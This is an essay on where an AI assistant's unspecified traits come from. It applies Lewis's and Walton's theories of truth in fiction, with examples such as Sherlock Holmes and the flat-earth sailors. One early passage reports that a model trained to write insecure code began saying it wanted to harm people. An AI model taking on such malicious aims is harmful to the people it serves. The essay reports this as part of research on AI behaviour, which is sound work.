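# What fills the gaps in an AI persona: the actual world, shared beliefs or the developer's intentions

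## Why an assistant's specification leaves most of its traits open

An AI assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude is a computer program that converses in ordinary language as a character with a name, a manner and, often, opinions. This character, called a persona, is distinct from the language model that produces its words. Developers describe the persona beforehand, in documents and through training, but users ask about far more than any description covers. No novel lists every fact about its hero either, yet readers take a great deal about the hero for granted, and philosophers such as David Lewis and Kendall Walton have proposed rules for what is true in a story when the text doesn't settle it. Those rules suggest where an assistant's answers about itself might come from when its developer never supplied any.

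### From predicted text to one character

A developer first trains a language model to predict text. This phase is called pretraining, and it uses an enormous amount of writing, called the pretraining corpus, which includes books, news articles, forum threads and code. The developer adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, until the model is good at predicting what comes next in a document from what came before. The resulting model is called a base model.

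This kind of prediction requires modeling the people in a text as well as the order of its words. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), a post from the AI company Anthropic, gives the example of a short story that a base model helped to write. Linda asks her ex-colleague David to recommend her for a job, not knowing that he wants it himself, and David writes a lukewarm reference. A model can hardly continue that story sensibly without some representation of what Linda believes and what David wants. The same is true of a speech by Barack Obama or an argument on a web forum. A base model therefore learns to continue text in many voices without having one of its own.

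A pretrained model can already serve as a crude assistant. The developer writes the input as a script with turns for a user and an "Assistant", puts the question in the user's turn and has the model continue the Assistant's. In 2021, researchers at Anthropic put fourteen sample conversations with a helpful Assistant before the script, which made another helpful reply the most likely continuation. Later, in post-training, the developer adjusts the model's parameters to make the replies it wants from the Assistant more likely and other replies less likely.

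After post-training, a model answers as one character by default, but it can still play others. *Many Are My Names* (2026) gives two examples from one Google model. As the default assistant, the model introduces itself as Gemma, a large language model from Google DeepMind. In a role-play, it is Lyra Silversong, an archivist who adjusts her spectacles and smooths a moss-green velvet robe before she gives her name.

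When a user asks something, the model computes a probability for each token (a word or a piece of one) that could begin the reply. The software draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats this until the reply is complete. An answer drawn this way is called a sample, and its probability is the product of the probabilities at each step. Suppose a user asks for the Assistant's favourite season, and the model gives autumn a probability of 0.6, spring 0.3 and everything else 0.1 (the numbers are invented). The same Assistant will then tell about 60% of the users who ask that its favourite season is autumn, and about 30% that it is spring.

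Marks and colleagues build on this picture with a thesis about what post-training does, which they credit largely to earlier writers. The fuller version, in *the persona selection model*, is that pretraining gives the model a distribution over personas, including various hypotheses about the Assistant, who might be helpful, rude or manipulative. Each post-training example then acts as evidence, adding weight to hypotheses on which the Assistant would have given that reply and reducing the weight of the others. The result is still a distribution, so the version of the Assistant a user meets depends partly on the conversation so far and on random sampling. On this view, one can predict the system's behaviour mainly by asking what the Assistant would do.

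The bookkeeping resembles Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities on evidence. For two hypotheses A and B about the Assistant:

odds of A over B after training = odds before training × P(training replies | A) ÷ P(training replies | B)

Let A be "likes autumn best" and B be "likes spring best", and suppose the training consists of questions about code and medicine. If A and B predict the same replies to those questions, the two probabilities on the right cancel, and training leaves the odds from pretraining unchanged. On this account, a trait has odds even if no trainer considered it.

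Few traits are so isolated. When researchers trained a model to write insecure code in response to simple requests, it also began to say it wanted to harm people. According to the persona selection model, this happened because someone who slips vulnerabilities into code is more likely than others to be malicious, so the training was also evidence of malice.

Marks and colleagues do not think that Bayesian updating captures everything, either. In one experiment they wrote a user's turn that promised the Assistant a pleasant task if a coin came up heads and a vile one if it came up tails, and they had the model finish the *user's* sentence. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. Across fifty variants, its base model typically stayed near even odds. A model that only predicted what users type would not favour heads, so post-training had changed more than the Assistant's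 own lines. It is therefore an open question how much of a system's behaviour the persona explains. Views range from the model being an alien agent that merely wears the Assistant as a mask to its being a neutral engine on which the Assistant runs. Marks and colleagues do not choose between these views, and they do not claim that the Assistant is one coherent character in every context.

### How soon the specification runs out

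The central claim of *the void* (nostalgebraist, 2025), an essay by a pseudonymous blogger, is that the character post-training selects was loosely specified from the start. The first developers asked for a helpful, honest and harmless assistant when the corpus contained no record of one for the model to imitate. *The Assistant's Ideal Self* (Yazan, 2026) similarly argues that the role defines what the assistant is for but leaves out what it is. The role comes with no biography and no memory that lasts from one conversation to the next. In the discussion that followed *the void*, nostalgebraist guessed that most or all of the salient qualities of today's assistants either were chosen by people early on, perhaps thoughtlessly, or arose as the models filled in details that nobody had specified.

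Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, replied that he agreed with most of nostalgebraist's essay but thought it underrated post-training. In Hubinger's toy model there are two personas, a good one and a bad one. More talk of misaligned AI in the corpus might shift the odds between them by a couple of bits (each bit is a factor of two), while the effect of post-training is many orders of magnitude larger. This is a strong argument about traits the trainers are aiming at, but a much weaker one about traits they don't train at all, such as the assistant's favourite season. Richard Ngo replied that people are under-described too. Being "Richard" does not settle what he should think of a blog post, so he works out an answer from what he already believes about himself.

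Chris Leong's reply was that there is less of a void than there used to be, because developers now write detailed specifications. The best-known example is Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026), in *Claude's Constitution*, who describe at length the values and behaviour that Anthropic intends for Claude, and Anthropic uses the text in training. It runs to more than 35,000 tokens, over ten times the length of the published system prompt for the model Claude Opus 4.5, as Willison (2026), in *Claude's new constitution*, noted. (A system prompt is a set of instructions that the model receives ahead of the user's first message.)

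A persona's *specification* is everything that explicitly determines what the persona is like: the developer's written documents, the system prompt and the answers the developer trains in directly. Gemma's statement of its name and maker is presumably one of these trained answers. A *gap* is a trait of the persona that the specification neither states nor implies. The *background* is the set of truths or beliefs we use to decide what a story or specification leaves open.

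A user making small talk might ask the Assistant which season it likes best, whether it is left-handed, or how its day is going. Even a long description of values and conduct leaves all of these open. The specification makes Claude an AI, but that rules out left-handedness only when combined with the fact that software has no hands, and a background consists of such facts.

Sampling from the model produces some text whether or not the specification covers the question, and even "I don't have a favourite" attributes something to the persona. In *Let LLMs be LLMs*, Dahlgren asked Claude how its day was going. Claude replied that the day had been interesting, full of conversations with people about creative writing, technical questions and philosophy. An assistant without memory across conversations has no means of recalling such a day, though a sociable person with a desk job might give the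 same answer.

Yazan tested the readiness to answer on a larger scale, using 32 qualities from psychological questionnaires for people, among them honesty, pride and a clear sense of what one is. For each of the 496 possible pairs, four models had to choose which quality a future update should improve. Yazan presented every pair in both orders and under eight framings, which made 31,744 responses in all, and told the models in the system message that there was no right answer and that nobody was scoring them. They gave a usable choice between 99.99% and 100% of the time.

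Some of the choices followed the specification closely. With the question in its basic form, honesty, which developers train for, won 84.3% of its match-ups on average, while pride won 9.7%. Clarity about oneself ranked just behind the moral qualities, though no job description obviously asks for it. Yazan suggests that the models may have absorbed it from the many texts about how poorly anyone understands them. However, the order of the options mattered a good deal. For Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen3.8-27B, nearly half of the decisive pairs flipped when the two options swapped places. A single answer, however fluent, is therefore weak evidence of a settled trait or of what fills a gap.

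### Whether an assistant is a fictional character

A theory of fiction looks promising here because readers of fiction face a comparable task. They have a finite text about a character, yet they agree on many things about the character that the text never mentions. Developers also make this comparison. In *The persona selection model*, a plain-language summary of the longer post, Anthropic tells users that they are talking to a character in an AI-generated story and can discuss its psychology as they would discuss Hamlet's.

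Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, takes the idea literally. Mallory argues that on most philosophical theories of meaning, a chatbot's output means nothing, because the program doesn't intend to communicate and follows no convention that it could have chosen to break. Yet people converse with chatbots and learn things from them. Joseph Weizenbaum, who wrote the early chatbot ELIZA, attributed this to delusion. His secretary, who had watched him work on the program for months, still asked him to leave the room while she talked to it. Mallory thinks she was playing a game of make-believe. In Mallory's view, ELIZA's output was a prop, like a doll that children treat as a baby, and the therapist ELIZA played was a fictional character.

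Such a game does not need an author. Mallory borrows an example from Walton in which cracks in a rock happen to spell out a story about three bears, which people could still read and enjoy. If that is right, we can still ask what is true in a story when a machine produced the words.

Friend and Goffin (2025), in *Chatbot-fictionalism and empathetic AI*, grant that make-believe views offer insight into how people deal with chatbots, but deny that these views resolve ethical concerns such as emotional dependency and exploitation. Their objection does not rule out using the analogy with fiction for other purposes.

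Keeling and Street (2026), in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, expressly deny that the characters in conversations with a language model are a special case of fictional characters. They are answering the philosopher Jonathan Birch, who holds that the companion in a chat is an illusion. Birch points out that one reply may come from a data centre in Vancouver and the next from Virginia, so nothing with a continuous mind is present throughout. Keeling and Street respond that the character emerges in the exchange between model and user, not inside any one model. They borrow a test from Daniel Dennett, on which a mind is real if attributing beliefs and desires predicts behaviour more efficiently than any lower-level description does. Characters in a game of Dungeons & Dragons fail this test because the players' own minds explain the game better.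 Keeling and Street argue that characters in conversations with a language model plausibly pass it, and they therefore treat them as a class of their own.

Someone who accepts that denial can still use the rules for filling gaps. Keeling and Street note that a prompt typically specifies the character in ordinary language, in as much or as little detail as its writer likes, so the characters they consider real also have gaps. Realism does change the status of an answer, because a stable preference for autumn would be a fact about the Assistant's mind if it helped to predict the Assistant's conduct. If the answer changes with the order of the options, Dennett's test gives no reason to posit a preference.

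A more serious weakness of the analogy with fiction is that the Assistant speaks for a real system, which has a manufacturer and a training history but no hands. Its descriptions of itself can be true or false of that system, whereas Hamlet has no real counterpart that could make his lines about himself false. In *The Assistant Axis* (2026), researchers gave role-play prompts to Llama 3.3 70B and then asked whether it was a large language model. One answer was that it was, "but I'm also an engineer". The first part is true of the system, but the second is true only within the role. Honesty is nostalgebraist's reason for thinking that the character should at least know it is an AI. Novelists don't owe readers this kind of honesty, so a rule that works well for novels might fill an assistant's gaps with falsehoods.

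Three things could fill the gaps in the specification: the actual world, the beliefs shared by the people who wrote the pretraining corpus, or the developer's intentions. In the first case, the Assistant's account of itself would match the facts about a language model running on a company's computers. In the second, it would match what those people commonly believe about AI systems, or about anyone who talks as the Assistant does. In the third, the Assistant would have the traits its developer intended, including those the developer never wrote down.

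## Sherlock Holmes and the actual world

The actual world is the easiest to recognize of the three possible sources for what a persona's specification leaves open, and philosophers usually illustrate it with Sherlock Holmes. Arthur Conan Doyle never wrote how many nostrils Holmes has, but every reader assumes he has two. Nor did Doyle write that Holmes's rooms at 221B Baker Street are nearer to Paddington Station than to Waterloo, but readers who know London assume that too. Both examples come from David Lewis. In Kendall Walton's terms, Holmes's profession is a *primary truth* of the stories, one that they directly establish, while his two nostrils and his being nearer to Paddington are *implied truths*. These implied truths match the actual world, where people have two nostrils and Baker Street is nearer to Paddington. But it is hard to state a general rule that takes the map of London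 from the actual world without also taking the fact that Holmes never lived there.

### Worlds where Watson is telling the truth

Taken literally, "Holmes lives in Baker Street" is false, because no such man existed. It sounds true because people hear it as short for "In the Holmes stories, Holmes lives in Baker Street". In *Truth in fiction*, Lewis (1978) set out to explain when the longer kind of sentence is true. He treated "in the fiction" as an operator, an expression that turns one sentence into another. "London is in Europe" and "no detective called Holmes ever lived in London" are both true, but when "in the Holmes stories" is added to each, the first stays true and the second becomes false. Whether the new sentence is true therefore depends on more than whether the original is true.

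Many actual truths contradict Doyle's text, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fiction* (2019). The simplest rule, which is to add every actual truth to the text and count whatever follows as true in the stories, therefore needs a filter. Lewis built one from possible worlds, which are complete ways that things might have been.

Lewis rejected defining what is true in the Holmes stories as whatever holds in all the worlds where their plot takes place. García-Carpintero's *Truth in Fiction Reprised* reconstructs his two reasons. The first is that working out the plot may already require knowing what is true in the stories, which would make the definition circular. The second comes from the philosopher Saul Kripke. Suppose that, unknown to Doyle, a Victorian detective called Holmes happened to do everything Holmes does in the stories. The plot would then have taken place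 in our world, but Doyle would still have made it up, and the name "Holmes" in his stories would not refer to that man.

Lewis's solution was to make the telling part of the story. On this view, an author of fiction pretends to be passing on facts. Doyle pretended to be Dr Watson, publishing memoirs of things Watson had seen. The relevant worlds are those where someone really does what Doyle pretended to do, so that the story is, in Lewis's phrase, "told as known fact". Our world can't be one of them, because here Doyle was writing fiction, no matter what any real detective did. In *Postscripts to "Truth in Fiction"*, Lewis (1983) recalled having thought this an artificial dodge. Walton's work persuaded him that it was not artificial, since storytellers and audiences play a game in which one side pretends to inform and the other pretends to learn.

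One could count something as true in the stories only if it holds in *every* world where they are told as known fact. García-Carpintero calls this Analysis 0. On this analysis, it is true that Holmes is a detective but not that he has two nostrils, because in some of these worlds he has a third that Watson never mentions. Nor is it true that Waterloo Station is some distance from Baker Street, because in some worlds it is around the corner. Very little is therefore true in the stories beyond what Doyle wrote. Lewis thought this suited people who tell us never to read anything into a story that isn't explicitly there, but most readers expect more.

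Analysis 1 ranks the worlds by how much they resemble ours:

"In fiction F, A" is true if and only if, among the worlds where F is told as known fact, some world where A is true is more similar to our world than any world where A is false.

Another clause covers stories that nobody could tell as known fact in any possible world, for instance because the plot is contradictory. It makes everything true in such stories, which Lewis regarded as a defect and later tried to repair.

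The analysis depends on what makes one world closer to ours than another. Lewis gave criteria for this in 1979, which *Truth in Fiction via Non-Standard Belief Revision* (Badura 2016) lists in order of importance. The first is that a close world avoids large, widespread violations of our laws of nature. The second is that it matches our world exactly over as much of space and time as possible. The third is that it avoids even small violations, and the last is that it is approximately similar to ours in particular facts. These criteria leave a good deal to judgement, and Badura accepts that any analysis based on similarity between worlds will be vague.

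### The Reality Principle and the walk to Paddington

In 1980 the literary theorist Marie-Laure Ryan gave the underlying idea a name, the *principle of minimal departure*: the world of a story stays as close to the actual world as it can. Walton's *Reality Principle* turns this into a rule for getting from primary truths to implied ones. Let p₁, …, pₙ be the primary truths of a fiction F. Then:

q is true in F if and only if (p₁ and … and pₙ) □→ q

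The symbol □→ stands for the counterfactual conditional "if it were the case that …, it would be the case that …". We suppose that the primary truths hold and ask what else would be true. Walton's version doesn't mention a narrator who knows the facts, and it can be combined with different theories of counterfactuals. On Lewis's theory, the counterfactual is true when some world with the primary truths and q is closer to ours than any world with the primary truths but without q, so the Reality Principle and Analysis 1 usually agree.

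Four worlds are enough to illustrate the comparison. The last column is about Inspector Lestrade, the Scotland Yard detective in the stories, whose blood type Doyle never specified.

| World | Do the primary truths hold? | London's stations | Lestrade's blood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ours | No | Where they are | No Lestrade |
| w₁ | Yes | Where they are | Type O |
| w₂ | Yes | Where they are | Type A |
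| w₃ | Yes | Paddington and Waterloo swapped | Type O |

Our own world is excluded because Holmes doesn't exist in it. Of the other three, w₁ and w₂ are equally close to ours, and w₃ is further away because its railways are arranged differently, which the stories don't require. Holmes lives nearer to Paddington than to Waterloo in both of the closest worlds, so this is true in the stories, even though he lives nearer to Waterloo in w₃. Under Analysis 0, it would not be true in the stories, because it is false in w₃.

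For "Lestrade has type O blood", we compare w₁ and w₂, and they tie. So neither this sentence nor its negation is true in the stories, although it is true in them that he either has type O blood or doesn't. Importing facts from the actual world therefore leaves some gaps open, as it should. The stories also leave open whether Holmes's liver is of average size, although it is true in them that he has one.

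The principle also produces ties where readers don't expect them. Bourne and Caddick Bourne (2022), in *Elusive Fictional Truth*, ask whether Harry Potter has false teeth. Readers assume he doesn't, but some real young people do, so a world where Harry has them need not differ from ours, in its facts or its laws, any more than a world where he has his own. The rarity of false teeth at his age doesn't break the tie, because it only makes it true in the books that young people *typically* have their own teeth.

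Bourne and Caddick Bourne think that readers fill gaps by leaving out possibilities they are allowed to ignore in a conversation. False teeth never come up, so readers assume that Harry's teeth are real, but that assumption can stop holding if someone points out that the books don't rule out false ones. If they are right, people fill some gaps with the typical case, and closeness to the actual world does not explain why.

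### The snake that could not climb

The best-known problem for Analysis 1 comes from "The Adventure of the Speckled Band". Julia Stoner has died in a locked bedroom. Holmes concludes that her stepfather, Dr Grimesby Roylott, put a venomous snake through a ventilator above her bed, and that the snake slid down a dummy bell-rope, bit her and climbed back when Roylott whistled.

In a 1970 article on how snakes move, the zoologist Carl Gans objected that the snake could not have climbed the rope. It was a Russell's viper, which is not a constrictor and therefore cannot brace folds of its body against a surface and pull itself along (concertina movement). Gans concluded that either the snake reached its victim in some other way or the case remains open. Futility Closet's *Truth in Fiction* (2014) reprints his conclusion.

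Lewis thought this was a serious problem. There are two kinds of world to compare, both with Watson publishing the story as fact. In one, Russell's vipers differ from ours and can climb ropes. In the other, the vipers are exactly like ours, Julia died in some other way, and Watson faithfully reports Holmes's mistaken solution. The second kind seems closer to our world, where detectives make mistakes but Russell's vipers don't climb ropes. Analysis 1 therefore makes it true in the story that Holmes bungled the case, which hardly any reader of "The Speckled Band" would accept.

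The argument works only if the primary truths leave open whether Holmes was right. Lewis thought they did, remarking that the story never quite says he was right. Franzén (2021) disputes this in *Fictional truth*, a defense of the Reality Principle. Near the end Watson writes, "Such are the true facts of the death of Dr. Grimesby Roylott". Roylott died when Holmes's cane drove the snake back through the ventilator, so Watson's statement covers more than who committed the murder. Franzén argues that even without that line, the story strongly implies that Holmes solved the case.

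Franzén's remedy is to include Watson's reliability among the primary truths. This rules out worlds where Watson is passing on a mistake, and in the closest remaining worlds this kind of snake can climb. A reader who prefers to distrust Watson can take as primary only that Watson *tells* us these things, and Holmes may then have been wrong. Franzén's remedy gives the right answer for "The Speckled Band", but it requires someone to decide how far to trust the narrator before applying the Reality Principle, and the facts about snakes don't settle that.

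It is also doubtful that the snake was a Russell's viper. Doyle called it a swamp adder. In an essay on the San Diego Natural History Museum's website, the herpetologist Laurence Klauber notes that Holmes and Watson find it coiled around the dead Roylott's head, with his staring eyes still visible. An adult Russell's viper weighs four or five pounds and would have tipped his head back and hidden his face. But Holmes may be wrong even if the snake was another species. Badura, following an earlier reconstruction, raises a problem about the whistle instead of the rope. Holmes's solution requires a snake that can hear the whistle, and if the snakes we know are deaf, as the argument assumes, Analysis 1 may again imply that he is wrong.

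In response, Lewis offered Analysis 2, which measures closeness from the world as Doyle's community believed it to be. That community had no shared belief that such snakes can't climb, so under this analysis Holmes's solution is still correct.

### Facts the author could not have known

Most facts unknown to an author don't affect the plot, but they raise a problem too. Suppose that Napoleon had exactly 100,001 hairs on his head at the battle of Austerlitz. Nothing in the Holmes stories conflicts with this, and a world where he had one hair fewer would differ from ours for no reason. Analysis 1 therefore makes it true in the stories that he had 100,001. Lewis similarly said that if purple gnomes turned out to be hiding in odd corners of the actual world, there would still be none in the worlds of Sherlock Holmes. The philosopher Richard Woodward considers such results of Analysis 1 highly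 counterintuitive, because they imply that not even the author could have known everything that is true in the story.

Franzén replies that everyone should accept this implication. In Dostoevsky's *Crime and Punishment*, Katerina Ivanovna is dying of consumption. Franzén expects everyone to agree that modern medicine could have treated her. If so, her illness is the tuberculosis we know, caused by a bacterium that scientists discovered only after Dostoevsky had written the novel. Franzén also asks why Napoleon's hair should be any different in a novel that doesn't mention it.

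The tuberculosis example shows that an author can be ignorant of something true in the story, but it gives less support to the claim about Napoleon's hairs. Dostoevsky gave Katerina Ivanovna a real disease, so it is natural to count the real nature of that disease as part of the story. Doyle's stories don't depend on Napoleon's head in any comparable way. Someone could accept that Katerina Ivanovna's disease is caused by a bacterium in the novel and still deny that facts about Napoleon's hairs are true in the Holmes stories. García-Carpintero thinks disputes like this one are clashes of intuition that can't be resolved unless the parties also say what gives a story its content.

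The disease example has a close parallel in AI personas. If the specification describes the Assistant as a language model, then under the Reality Principle whatever is true of such a model is also true of the Assistant, including things its developer has not yet discovered.

A variant of the objection concerns events that happened after a story was written. The philosopher Diane Proudfoot objects that Analysis 1 makes it true in the Holmes stories, and even in Greek comedy, that English-speaking philosophy took a scientific turn in the late twentieth century. Walton similarly objects that it would be true in "Goldilocks and the Three Bears" that Hillary and Tenzing were the first to climb Everest.

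Franzén answers with an old puzzle about counterfactuals. "If Nixon had pressed the button, there would have been a nuclear holocaust" seems true. Yet a world where he presses it and a tiny miracle cuts the wire is much more like ours than a world in ruins is. Lewis responded that exact match with our history counts mainly up to shortly before the supposed event. After that, the closest worlds follow laws like ours, even if their history becomes very different from ours. Franzén applies the same idea to fiction. If there had been talking bears, we have no reason to think later history would have gone as it did, so Everest is not part of the world of "Goldilocks".

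This works less well for realistic stories. A consulting detective in Baker Street breaks no laws of nature and needn't have altered the twentieth century. Badura considered the same criteria for closeness and concluded that they do bring late twentieth-century philosophy into the Holmes stories. In a later paper, Badura and Francesco Berto raised the 2016 American presidential election and objected that the stories are not about Donald Trump. Franzén is unsure whether Trump would still have won if Holmes had existed, but if he would, Franzén sees nothing wrong with Trump's win being true in the stories. Something can be true in a story that isn't about it, such as that Holmes plays his violin with a bow.

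### A stock of facts in place of a rule

*The Real Foundation of Fictional Worlds* (Friend, 2017) defends the actual world as the background to every story but gives up the Reality Principle as a general rule. Its alternative, the *Reality Assumption*, is that everything actually true is also true in a story unless the work excludes it. Under the Reality Principle, readers start with the primary truths and work out what would follow from them. The Reality Assumption supplies facts that readers can use in whatever inferences they make, and is not itself a rule of inference. On this view, London's actual geography is part of the Holmes stories from the outset, and a reader only has to combine it with Holmes's address to work out how far he lives from Paddington.

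The difference matters most in stories that depart far from reality. In Douglas Adams's *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*, the Earth is a supercomputer designed by intelligent mice, and a spaceship outruns light by passing through every point in the universe at once. To apply the Reality Principle, we would have to know how people would behave in such a world, and any guess would be rash. Yet readers easily understand the reactions of the hero, Arthur Dent. The Reality Assumption explains why. Adams's inventions exclude certain facts about planets and space travel but not ordinary human psychology, so readers can still rely on it.

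Franzén doubts that this position is far from the Reality Principle as *Fictional truth* defends it. The two positions differ mainly on whether any rule we could write down would generate all the implied truths of every story. Friend thinks no such rule would, partly because implied truths also depend on conventions, such as the convention that dragons breathe fire.

Friend supports the Reality Assumption with experiments on how people read. In a 1992 experiment by Gernsbacher, Goldsmith and Robertson, participants read about Tom, who steals money from the till of a shop where his friend Joe works. Tom later learns that Joe has lost his job over the missing money. The text doesn't describe Tom's feelings. Participants then read a sentence about how long his guilt, pride or shyness would last, depending on the version. They read it faster when the emotion was guilt.

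The final sentence might itself have prompted participants to think about Tom's feelings, so in a further experiment the researchers left it out and asked participants to pronounce a printed word as quickly as possible. They were slower when the word didn't match the emotion the story implied, which suggests that they had inferred Tom's feelings as they read. In 1994 Haenggi, Gernsbacher and Bolliger replicated the reading-time result and found the same pattern for inferences about where things are. Skilled and unskilled readers both showed this pattern, so the inferences seem to take little effort.

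These results are good evidence that readers use what they know about people without being told to, but weaker evidence that the actual world fills the gaps in a story. Participants brought beliefs about guilt to the story, and those beliefs happen to be true, so the experiments can't show whether the facts or the readers' beliefs filled the gaps. Friend acknowledges part of this. Readers who began with ordinary knowledge of human emotion would also reach the same conclusion about Tom by asking what the author meant them to infer.

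Weisberg and Goodstein (2009) had participants read three stories, from wholly realistic to very unrealistic, and judge whether various actual truths with no bearing on the plot also held in them. These were mathematical truths (2 + 2 = 4), scientific truths (people have hearts), social conventions (it is rude to pick one's nose) and facts that could easily have been otherwise (Washington, D.C., is the capital of the United States). Participants accepted about three-quarters of the mathematical truths in all three stories. They accepted about three-quarters of the scientific truths in the realistic story and about half in the less realistic ones. In the least realistic story, they still accepted more than a quarter of the social conventions.

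Friend takes this to show that readers consistently bring some facts into a story and adjust for how realistic it is. That is a reasonable reading, but the results don't fit a strict version of the Reality Assumption. Participants declined to import about a quarter of the mathematical and scientific truths, even though nothing in a realistic story excludes arithmetic.

Readers found it harder to set the actual world aside in a 1998 study by Graesser and colleagues, which used chapters of Alan Lightman's novel *Einstein's Dreams*. In each chapter time behaves strangely, such as by running backwards or in a circle. Most readers correctly judged inferences that fitted ordinary time, but those with little literary training did no better than chance on inferences that depended on the chapter's strange version of time.

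Even with all these facts available, a story leaves some things undecided. For Friend, a work *invites* us to imagine something if we would have to choose it over its opposite should the question arise. In *Gulliver's Travels*, Jonathan Swift never mentions Gulliver's internal organs, and readers needn't think about them. But if someone asked whether Gulliver had any, it would be absurd to say no, so the book invites us to imagine that he does. Swift seems to have left Gulliver's eye colour open, so one reader may picture brown eyes and another blue, and neither is wrong. The book *permits* both colours without inviting either, and only what it invites us to imagine is true in it.

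The same distinction applies to a persona. A specification that makes the Assistant a language model invites us to think that it isn't left-handed. But nothing about language models makes autumn a more likely favourite season than spring, so the actual world at most permits us to think that the Assistant has a favourite.

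## The flat-earth sailors and the beliefs of a community

Some stories seem to contain things that the storyteller never mentions and that are false in the actual world. Walton (1990), in *Mimesis as make-believe*, imagines a culture where everyone firmly believes that the earth is flat and that a ship may fall off if it sails too far out. A storyteller there tells of bold mariners who sail far out to sea. He doesn't mention the shape of the earth or the danger, because he and his listeners assume that the earth in the story is as they think it really is. They all assume that the story's ocean has a precipice somewhere.

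Under the Reality Principle, the earth in the story is round and has no precipice, because a crew sailing far out would not have changed the shape of the planet. The mariners might still drown or starve, but they would not face the danger that makes them seem so bold to the listeners. Walton's *Mutual Belief Principle* uses the shared beliefs of the storyteller's society in place of the facts, so the story does have a precipice.

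### Worlds as a community believes them to be

Lewis had already proposed something similar in 1978. His Analysis 2 compares the same worlds as Analysis 1, but by how closely they resemble the world as the storyteller's community believed it to be.

Lewis defined this in two steps. An *overt belief* is one that nearly everyone in the community holds and that nearly everyone thinks nearly everyone else holds. A belief that most people hold but keep to themselves, each thinking it eccentric, is not overt. A *collective belief world* is a possible world where all the community's overt beliefs are true. Analysis 2 is then:

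"In fiction F, A" is true if and only if every collective belief world of the community in which F originated is more similar to some world where F is told as known fact and A is true than to any world where F is told as known fact and A is false.

Analysis 2 also keeps the other clause of Analysis 1, on stories that nobody could tell as known fact.

A community has many collective belief worlds because it has no overt beliefs about most things. The mariners' listeners overtly believe that the sea has an edge, but suppose they have no shared view of how far away it is. The edge is 500 miles from shore in one collective belief world and 5,000 miles in another. Whichever of these worlds we start from, the most similar worlds where the tale is fact have an edge, so it is true in the story that the sea has an edge. The distance varies with the starting point, so no particular distance is true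 in the story.

By the same reasoning, the exact number of hairs on Napoleon's head is not part of what is true in the Holmes stories. Badura and Berto, in *Truth in Fiction, Impossible Worlds, and Belief Revision* (2018), apply this reasoning to Donald Trump's election. Under Analysis 2, it is neither true nor false in the stories that Trump wins. But they complain that it is still true in the stories that he either wins or doesn't, although the stories have nothing to do with him.

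Analysis 2 also makes Holmes's solution in "The Speckled Band" correct, at least if Doyle's readers took for granted that snakes can climb, which seems likely.

Walton's version is simpler, and differs from the Reality Principle only in what the society has to believe. With p₁, …, pₙ as the primary truths of F:

**Reality Principle:** q is true in F if and only if (p₁ and … and pₙ) □→ q

**Mutual Belief Principle:** q is true in F if and only if the storyteller's society mutually believes that (p₁ and … and pₙ) □→ q

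Lewis starts from the community's beliefs and works out what would be true if the story took place in a world where those beliefs were correct, including consequences that nobody in the community has noticed. Walton's formula requires the society to believe the conditional itself, that if the story's primary truths held, the implied truth would hold too. Fermat's Last Theorem is true in Emily Brontë's *Wuthering Heights* on Lewis's analysis, because it is true in every possible world, but not on Walton's, because Brontë's contemporaries did not mutually believe it. The two versions usually agree on everyday matters. An implied truth is whatever would be true if the primary truths held and the world were otherwise as the storyteller's community openly believes it to be.

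For an AI persona, the counterpart of the precipice would be a popular mistake about computers. Suppose a specification describes the Assistant as an AI without mentioning memory, and nearly everyone believes that AI systems remember every conversation they have had. The Mutual Belief Principle then implies that the Assistant remembers every conversation, if the relevant community is the people who wrote the pretraining corpus, while the Reality Principle implies that it remembers only what the software stores.

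### Whose beliefs count

Lewis and Walton both look to the society a story came from, but a storyteller can belong to several communities at once. Badura discusses Klaus Mann's novel *Mephisto*, which has a Jewish character called Dora Martin. If the novel's community of origin is Nazi Germany, its overt beliefs include the belief that Jews are an inferior race, and Analysis 2 makes it true in the novel that Dora Martin is inferior. Mann didn't intend that. As Badura concedes, Mann published the novel from exile, so it arguably originated among people with quite different beliefs. Analysis 2 doesn't specify which community to use.

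Appealing to exile doesn't help when the author stays in the country. Badura and Berto imagine Kurt, a progressive writer who opposes the regime from inside Nazi Germany. His novel has a Jewish hero, Shlomi, and a Nazi antagonist, Becker. Analysis 2 makes it true in the novel that Shlomi is a lesser human being than Becker. The philosophers Bonomi and Zucchi raised this objection in 2003.

Merel Semeijn notes in a 2023 paper for the European Society for Aesthetics that Walton suggested the Reality Principle may work better for moral facts. One could then import a community's beliefs about the sea but not its beliefs about right and wrong. Moral and nonmoral beliefs are hard to separate, though, because people who think a race inferior usually also hold false nonmoral beliefs about biology.

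Contradictory beliefs cause a more technical problem. Suppose a community overtly believes that the sea ends at a precipice and also that it goes on forever. No possible world makes both beliefs true, so this community has no collective belief worlds. Analysis 2 sets a condition on *every* such world, so the condition holds trivially, and every sentence is true in every story the community tells.

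Disagreement is easier to handle, at least in clear cases. If half of the storyteller's society thought the earth was round, there would be no overt belief about its shape, so its shape in the tale would be undetermined. But "nearly everyone" is too vague to settle how many dissenters are enough. Semeijn considers a threshold of more than half or somewhere higher, and also considers letting truth in fiction come in degrees, since people hold beliefs more or less firmly.

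Even if we settle on a community, later readers may not know what it believed. Someone who found the mariners' tale in an old manuscript would see no sign of a precipice. To learn that the story contains one, they would need evidence of what people in that society believed and what they thought their neighbours believed. *Wuthering Heights* raises a milder version of this problem. Heathcliff leaves and returns as a rich gentleman, and to see why that matters, readers need to know something about English attitudes to class in the late eighteenth century. Badura and Berto point out that Brontë could rely on her contemporaries to know this.

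### Reading as pretended belief revision

Badura and Berto rebuild Analysis 2 on a theory of how people change their minds. In this theory, each person ranks worlds by plausibility and believes whatever is true in all the top-ranked ones. When someone accepts a new sentence, every world where it is true moves ahead of every world where it is false, and the order within each group stays the same. Readers of fiction do this with each sentence they read, but only in make-believe, and they return to their old ranking when they close the book. Something is true in a story if it holds in all the worlds that the community, starting from its common beliefs, ranks as most plausible after taking in the text.

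The table below illustrates this with the mariners' tale. Each entry gives a world's rank before and after people hear that some mariners sailed far out. The ranks are invented, but they reflect what each group believes.

| World | Storyteller's audience | Modern readers |
|---|---|---|
| Flat earth, no such mariners | 1 → 3 | 3 → 4 |
| Flat earth, with the mariners | 2 → 1 | 4 → 2 |
| Round earth, no such mariners | 3 → 4 | 1 → 3 |
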